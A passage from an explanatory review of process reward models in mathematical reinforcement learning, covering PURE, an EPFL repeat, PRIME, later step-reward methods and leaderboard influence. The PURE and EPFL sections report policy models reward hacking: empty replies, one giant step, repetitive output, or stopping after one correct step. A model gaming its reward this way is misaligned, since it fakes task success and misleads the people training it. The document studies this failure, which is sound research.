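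The best-known result, 53.3%, depends on one small benchmark. On the 40 problems of AMC23, the model trained with both rewards solved 33, and the other two versions solved 24 each. On the remaining four benchmarks, it led each of them by an average of only 0.6 points. With the other two base models, the combined reward beats answer checks alone by more than 3 points even without AMC23. The Qwen2.5-7B figures need some caution because the paper gives the same five benchmark scores for the PRM-only run and, in a later test, for a run with both rewards. One set is probably a copying error.

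When the scores were summed, training collapsed at training step 25, even with answer checks on a tenth of the problems. By step 80 the model's average had fallen to about 30, below its starting point. In one solution from training, the first three steps planned the work and scored well, but some of the six steps that carried out the plan were wrong. Summing made the planning steps more likely and the wrong steps less likely, so the policy model learned to plan without solving anything.

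Checking answers on every problem also prevents this collapse. *Logs of PURE* reports that summing averaged 51.2% when the team checked answers on all 8,000 problems, while PURE's worst-step rule averaged 50.9% with the same number of answers. The rule therefore seems to matter mainly when a developer has few answers to check against.

Cheng and colleagues describe several other failures:

- **Empty replies.** With PRM scores alone, even the worst-step rule led to reward hacking, which began around step 270 in one run. The policy model replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing at all. A PRM of this kind scores each step from the text so far, so it can't tell that no solution will follow. A harmless remark that scores 0.98 beats the correct solution to the baker's problem, whose lowest score is 0.95.
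- **One enormous step.** One choice of baseline penalised solutions for having more steps. The policy model stopped using blank lines, which mark the steps, and wrote the whole solution as a single step.
- **Endless repetition.** In a run with answer checks and double weight on the PRM's scores, the policy model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still contained the right answer. Neither the answer check nor the PRM rejected them, and training collapsed within five updates.

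### The EPFL team's repeat of PURE

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (EPFL, May 2026) ran a similar experiment with PURE's code and the same three base models. It compared uPRM, its PRM trained without labels, with an otherwise identical PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels, and ran each combination of reward and policy model three times.

Training with the human-labelled PRM ended in reward hacking for all three policy models, even with answer checks on a tenth of the problems. When the PRM was the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 of the planned 532 updates, while the 1.5B model lasted several hundred. The models eventually wrote empty or almost empty replies, which received a reward of about 0.65 from the PRM. Adding answer checks did not reliably delay the collapse, and made it come earlier in one run with the 1.5B model.

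This contradicts PURE's finding that checking a tenth of the answers is enough to prevent hacking. Both groups trained their PRMs on PRM800K and used nearly the same settings for the policy models, but their PRMs had different base models. Whether a few answer checks are enough may therefore depend on the PRM.

uPRM held up better. Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training without signs of hacking, whether or not the team added answer checks. Qwen2.5-7B began to exploit uPRM after about 100 updates, by writing one correct opening step and stopping. Given the equation |2n − 7| = 3, it explained that 2n − 7 must equal 3 or −3 and ended there. The PRM scored this 0.99, and as a judgement of that one step the score is reasonable.

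The table averages the published scores on MATH, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. A dagger marks results from the last saved version before hacking began in at least one run.

| Policy model | Answer checks only | Human-labelled PRM | Human-labelled PRM and checks | uPRM | uPRM and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | Collapsed | 47.2† | **48.6**† | 48.2† |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | Collapsed | Collapsed | **54.3** | 54.1 |
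| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8† | 46.5† | **47.3** | 47.2 |

Even training with the human-labelled PRM improved the 1.5B model before the model learned to exploit the reward. A developer without an answer key might be able to stop training in time by watching for a sudden drop in response length. The advantage over answer checks is clear only for the 1.5B model. For the two larger models, it is less than two points, which is about as much as scores vary between runs on some of the benchmarks.

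To find the source of uPRM's resistance, the team used uPRM to label the steps in PRM800K and trained another PRM on those labels in the ordinary way. Qwen2.5-7B exploited this PRM too, but by writing complete solutions as one long step instead of giving empty replies. The pattern of the labels therefore seems to influence how a policy model exploits a PRM more than the PRM's training method does, though the team tested this with only one policy model.

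### PRIME updates the PRM during training

PURE and the EPFL team kept the PRM fixed while the policy model changed. PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, released in February 2025, updates both together. It uses the implicit rewards behind EurusPRM, which come from a model trained only on final answers. Each round of training works as follows:

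1. The policy model writes four solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard.
2. The PRM assigns a reward to every token.
3. The results of the answer check train the PRM.
4. The algorithm computes separate advantages from the token rewards and the answer check, adds them, and updates the policy model.

This design addresses all three of DeepSeek's objections. Token rewards don't depend on where a step begins or ends, and the PRM learns from answer checks that training already requires. Cui and colleagues also object to step labels because a wrong step can still help by ruling out an approach.

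Their policy model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B after some fine-tuning. These are average scores on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks:

| Training | Updates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 28.8 |
| Answer checks only | 240 | 36.9 |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 592 | **43.9** |

PRIME reached the same training reward as answer checks alone in 40% as many updates. Each update took 680 seconds instead of 531, so PRIME needed about half the time overall. In a longer comparison of 800 updates, it kept a lead of 3.7 points.

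Updating the PRM was essential. The team trained one PRM in advance on 500,000 additional solutions and kept it fixed. At first it separated right solutions from wrong ones well, but it got steadily worse as the policy model changed. PRMs updated during training improved, and the best one began as a copy of the starting policy model, with no prior training as a PRM. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) shows the same danger in models that generate text by refining it over several passes. The scores given by a fixed PRM rose steadily during training while accuracy on MATH fell.

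PRIME always keeps the answer check, so its results don't show that an updated PRM could safely replace that check. The results also provide little evidence about whether rewarding correct steps helps, because the EurusPRM models, which use the same kind of reward, were poor at locating errors. PRIME's advantage more likely comes from spreading credit over the tokens of a solution than from recognising mistakes.

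PRIME's lead also depends on the baseline. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison on five mathematics benchmarks, PRIME's final model averaged 48.9%, while their own run, which started from the same base model but used only answer checks as rewards, averaged 48.3%. The two runs used different data, and PRIME also trained on programming problems, but a well-tuned run without a PRM evidently came close.

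### Step scores under an answer check

Research has since moved towards rewards that a program can verify, as *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes. Several methods from 2026 still use step scores but limit what the scores can do. *VeriGate* (2026) treats the main problem as how to add step-level feedback to GRPO without losing the reliability of the answer check.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a PRM only to compare solutions with similar outcomes. In a simplified version of the method, two right solutions might have process scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong ones 0.95 and 0.75. Subtracting each pair's average gives +0.1 and −0.1 in both cases. The wrong pair's higher process scores therefore give it no advantage over the right pair, and the answer check determines which pair gets the higher reward.

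*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) lets the answer override the PRM. For a problem whose answer is 117, a response gets 1.0 for 117 and 0.6 for 118, a known near miss. The process score counts only if the response gives neither number, and reasoning that goes in circles loses 0.3. This can help a model that almost never solves the problem, because when every solution in a group fails, an answer check scores them all the same. But someone has to know the likely near miss in advance, which is impractical for thousands of problems.

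*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) addresses a different weakness of answer checks, which penalise the correct opening of a failed solution along with the mistake. Its method penalises the error but not the correct steps before it, so in the baker's failed attempt the policy model would no longer lose credit for 4 × 15 = 60. The method depends on locating the first error, the skill that ProcessBench measures, and it does not reward the policy model for simply adding steps.

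Step rewards are also used to train agents, often without a separately trained PRM. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) adds a weighted step reward to the advantage from the final result. *DeepTool* (2026) compares each tool call with a reference action but does not score the reasoning before it, so the policy model can reach the right action through different reasoning.

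Open PRMs still have two uses in mathematics with an answer key. They rank or guide solutions, and they give extra feedback in training while a program checks the answers. A PRM would be most valuable as the main reward for proofs and other work that has no answer to check. Reward hacking is also hardest to prevent in such work, because the usual safeguard, a program that checks answers, is missing.

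## Did leaderboards drive the uptake of step supervision?

Groups kept releasing new PRMs even though Qwen's best open PRM improved on majority voting by only about three points and many developers came to prefer answer checks as the main reward in training. The evidence suggests that published scores influenced how developers built PRMs from December 2024 onwards, but that the wish to raise those scores doesn't explain well why developers took up step supervision.

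The evidence that leaderboards drove the uptake of step supervision is mixed. In favour of the claim, some developers chose their labels by score, some compared their models with convenient rivals, and some released PRMs without a settled use. Against it, some took up step supervision before it had a leaderboard, some published results that made their own models look weak, and some criticised a measure on which they did well.

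### Releases before ProcessBench

Math-Shepherd, RLHFlow and Skywork justified their PRMs by best-of-N accuracy, mostly on GSM8K, MATH and similar problem sets. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team later wrote that developers had optimised most PRMs for best-of-N, though their evidence is indirect.

A best-of-N gain also benefits anyone who wants right answers, so reporting one doesn't show that a developer was chasing a ranking. Skywork's release, for example, included a new 8-billion-parameter policy model that averaged 58.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks with one attempt per problem. Using the 7B PRM to choose among 64 attempts raised the average to 67.3%. This made the release look stronger, but it would also give more right answers to a user who could run 64 attempts per problem.

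Skywork also published some unfavourable results. In 15 comparisons on programming tests, using the PRM to choose among 64 programs beat a single attempt 11 times, tied once and lost three times. On the programming test HumanEval, the PRM lowered the score of Skywork's own policy model from 82.9% to 81.1%.

Skywork released its PRMs in November 2024 with no published evidence that they could find a wrong step. Its to-do list included adding results from step-level tests.

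### How ProcessBench changed Qwen's labels

The best evidence that a benchmark shaped step supervision is the Qwen team's account of its own work. Like other groups, Zhang and colleagues began by training on Monte Carlo labels and evaluating with best-of-N. They write that their first PRMs did poorly on both ProcessBench and best-of-8, which led them to reconsider both the labels and the tests.

"The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning" compared four sources of step labels. Its own Monte Carlo labels produced the best PRM for choosing answers, so best-of-N alone would have led to a different choice from the consensus filter used for the released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models. The filter made only a marginal difference in best-of-8 but clearly helped on ProcessBench. A team without a step-level test would have had little reason to build it.

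A month after releasing ProcessBench, the Qwen team released the open PRM that led it. The first paragraph of the model page advertises both best-of-N and ProcessBench results, but the worked example shows error-finding. In a problem about plastic flamingos, the second step miscounts the pink ones. The PRM scores the four steps 1.00, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.00, so it flags the mistake but gives full marks to the last step, which states the wrong answer (30 instead of 24).

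Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the best way to use PRMs in reinforcement learning was still unexplored. Releasing a reward model without a tested way to use it as a reward fits the view that leaderboards drove uptake. But the model could already be used to rank solutions and guide search. The team also had a reason to want it for training, since Zheng and colleagues had argued in the ProcessBench paper that right answers with flawed steps reveal a limitation of rewarding a model only for its answers.

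### One set of baselines for two years

Researchers competed more openly for rank in later papers. In *R-PRM*, She, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM that writes an analysis of each step before judging it. The abstract reports gains of 11.9 points on ProcessBench and 8.5 on PRMBench over "strong baselines", without naming them. Both figures are leads over Qwen's PRM800K model, which was trained on the same human-labelled dataset, so the comparison is a fair test of the method. R-PRM's ProcessBench score of 70.4 was below the 73.5 of Qwen's released 7B model.

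The abstract also reports a gain of more than 8.5 points in answer accuracy compared with a single attempt. Search guided by R-PRM reached 49.4%, only 1.4 points more than majority voting over eight attempts.

R-PRM copies the scores for 11 of the 14 baselines in its ProcessBench table from Qwen's January 2025 paper. Copying scores saves computing time and lets readers compare papers, but it can spread mistakes. R-PRM lists the PRM800K model's average as 58.5, although its four subset scores average 56.5. The mistake reduces the paper's headline gain by two points, so it looks like carelessness rather than an attempt to make R-PRM look better.

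The same rows were still in use in November 2026. The GPRM paper, by Zhang and colleagues in a different group that includes Alibaba researchers, lists 16 baselines for ProcessBench. Ten have the same average scores as in Qwen's paper from almost two years earlier. The GPRM paper gives Skywork's 7B model a PRMBench score of 65.1, while the R-PRM paper gives it 36.2. PRMBench's own paper contains both numbers, probably because of different cut-offs, so a later paper can make Skywork look strong or weak depending on which score it copies.

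GPRM's abstract reports leads of 7.8 points on PRMBench and 5.4 on ProcessBench over strong baselines. Those are its leads over R-PRM, and its leads over GenPRM-7B, a stronger rival also in its tables, are only 7.2 and 1.5 points. The ProcessBench table omits both of Qwen's released PRMs, although the PRMBench table includes the smaller one. Qwen's 72B model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, higher than GPRM's 75.8, so omitting it, whatever the reason, makes GPRM appear to be the leading PRM.

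The evidence that developers put first changed after ProcessBench appeared:

| Date | PRM | Main evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2023 | Math-Shepherd | Best-of-256 and reinforcement learning, on GSM8K and MATH |
| Nov 2024 | RLHFlow | Best-of-1,024 on GSM8K and MATH |
| Nov 2024 | Skywork | Best-of-64 on mathematics and programming |
| Jan 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Best-of-8 and **ProcessBench** |
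| Mar 2025 | R-PRM | **ProcessBench and PRMBench**, then answer accuracy |
| Nov 2026 | GPRM | **PRMBench and ProcessBench**, then agent errors and guided search |

### What the Qwen team said it wanted

Zheng and colleagues present ProcessBench as a step towards scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. They state this aim in the abstract, introduction and conclusion. Any team can state such an aim, so the benchmark's design and results are better evidence.

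Much of the benchmark's design fits this account. The Qwen team recruited doctoral-level experts to label natural mistakes, although planting errors would have been cheaper. It also tested general models alongside PRMs, and the best general models scored highest. This result was awkward for anyone promoting PRMs, including the team itself, whose own PRM800K model scored below several general models.

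The results did make another Qwen product look good. One of the two main findings in the abstract is that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model Qwen had just released, was the best open model and competitive with GPT-4o, although QwQ had eight attempts at each case and GPT-4o had one.

The benchmark is also an imperfect fit for its stated aim. The team discarded solutions that its experts could not agree on, but those are closer to the problem of scalable oversight than solutions that experts can label confidently.

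Qwen's criticism of best-of-N is harder to interpret. The team argued that the measure inflates the scores of weak PRMs, even though its own 7B PRM led all the others of similar size on best-of-8. This is evidence against the idea that the team was simply pursuing rank. But the argument also favoured Qwen, because its model led the best PRM from another group by only 2.7 points on best-of-8 but by 31 points on ProcessBench. The team may have both believed the criticism and benefited from it.

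ProcessBench gave PRM developers a common target, whether or not its team intended to. Papers from other groups, such as SCAN and ActPRM, used its scores to choose thresholds and compare settings. Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, wrote a PRM training guide that uses ProcessBench as the test. PRMs became much better at finding the first error in solutions written by models from 2024. This is a narrower skill than overseeing stronger systems, which the team had in mind, and Qwen's 72B PRM did far worse on the proofs by newer models in Hard2Verify.

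### The effort to reproduce o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, without disclosing how it was trained. Its accuracy on hard mathematics rose with the amount of computation it used per problem. PRMs offered one way to get a similar effect from open models, because they can guide a search through many partial solutions.

The timing fits in part. Some open PRMs came before o1, including Math-Shepherd, Llemma-PRM800K-7B and ReasonEval-7B, but two of the main releases came soon after it. RLHFlow's *Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Deepseek-Data* (2024) went online on 8 November, and Skywork's models followed that month. ProcessBench didn't appear until 9 December, so a step-level leaderboard can't have prompted either release.

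Skywork named its series "Skywork o1 Open", described the models as having "o1-like slow thinking", and presented them as more than "mere reproductions" of OpenAI's o1. Two of the three models in the series were PRMs.

Hugging Face released *Search and Learn*, a code collection, on 16 December 2024. Its stated purpose is to fill the gap left by OpenAI's secrecy about o1. In the accompanying article, *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, Beeching, Tunstall and Rush describe months of work to reproduce results on test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Their main guide was DeepMind's *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, which came without code.

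They used a PRM to choose and guide solutions by small Llama models on 500 MATH problems. Their main findings were:

- **Efficiency.** With a 1-billion-parameter policy model, beam search over 4 solutions matched best-of-16, and beam search over 16 matched best-of-256.
- **Accuracy.** The 1B model reached nearly 55%, compared with the 30.6% that Meta reported for it without search. With 32 solutions per problem, it matched an 8B model.
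- **Size.** With the best search method for each difficulty level, a 3B model beat Llama 3.1 70B.
- **Easy problems.** Beam search often did worse than best-of-N, and sometimes worse than majority voting. One highly scored step could make all the remaining attempts follow the same path.

The team split the search into separate trees to reduce that last problem, and this helped when there were many solutions. Cinquin and colleagues later found no advantage for beam search with a stronger 7B policy model, so the large gains may depend on a weak policy model.

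Hugging Face's researchers thought o1 appeared to check its own work, but they did not claim that it contained a PRM. They described self-checking as the ultimate goal and treated PRMs as a practical substitute. They noted that few open PRMs existed and asked other developers to release more. They also cited ProcessBench, then a week old, as evidence of the limits of current verifiers.

Some of the same people made PRMs easier to train. Tunstall was one of four contributors to *PRM Trainer*, a tool in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models. The documentation still labels the tool experimental. The documentation's example trains a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a tenth of Math-Shepherd's data in about an hour on eight GPUs.

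That example also shows that a convenient tool can pass on poor labels. The problem concerns a class of 45 students, a third of whom are under 11. The first step of the sample solution calculates the number under 11 as "11-1/3=7", when the right number is 15. The label marks the step as correct, probably because one of Math-Shepherd's continuations still reached the right answer. The trained model also judges the step correct, and the documentation describes this result as "a win".

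The o1 explanation has limits. OpenAI, DeepMind and Math-Shepherd's team had worked on step supervision before o1. RLHFlow set out to reproduce Math-Shepherd, and neither Qwen paper presents its work as an attempt to reproduce o1. Better open base models also came out at about the same time, including the Qwen2.5-Math models that Skywork and Qwen both used for their PRMs. A group could have released a PRM that autumn simply because good ones had become easier to make.

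Several groups turned to PRMs within a few months, and o1 explains that timing better than leaderboards do, since best-of-N tests on GSM8K and MATH had existed for years. But the effort to match o1 overlapped with the pursuit of scores. Hugging Face measured its success by accuracy on MATH, and much of o1's appeal came from its test results.

### Download figures

If leaderboard scores drove the use of PRMs, the highest-scoring models should also be the most popular. The available monthly download counts don't show a consistent pattern:

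| PRM | ProcessBench F1 | Downloads in one month | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 22,868 | April 2025 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | **123,787** | June 2026* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 1,915 | March 2025 |
| RLHFlow 8B, DeepSeek data | 26.6 | 33,368 | June 2025* |

*From an unofficial copy of the model's page.

RLHFlow's model had about 17 times as many downloads as Qwen's PRM800K model, although its ProcessBench score was less than half as high. The download counts come from different months, so the ratio is rough, but a gap that large suggests that many users chose a PRM for reasons other than benchmark scores, such as existing code or tutorials.

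Downloads of Qwen's released 7B model rose more than fivefold between the two dates, well after DeepSeek-R1 had turned many developers away from PRMs as training rewards. The counts don't record whether people used the model to select answers, filter training data or provide a baseline for another paper, and automated jobs can download the same model many times.

By October 2025, Hugging Face's search code, *Search and Learn*, had 1,109 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like, and other developers had made 123 copies of it. Its last code change was in May 2025.

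The figures for ProcessBench itself are weaker. A June 2026 index of research papers lists 4,891 downloads of Zheng and colleagues' dataset and 11 papers that use it. The index is incomplete, since at least a dozen papers from 2025 alone report ProcessBench scores. Even a full count would mostly measure how many researchers published scores, and many people who use a PRM never publish any.
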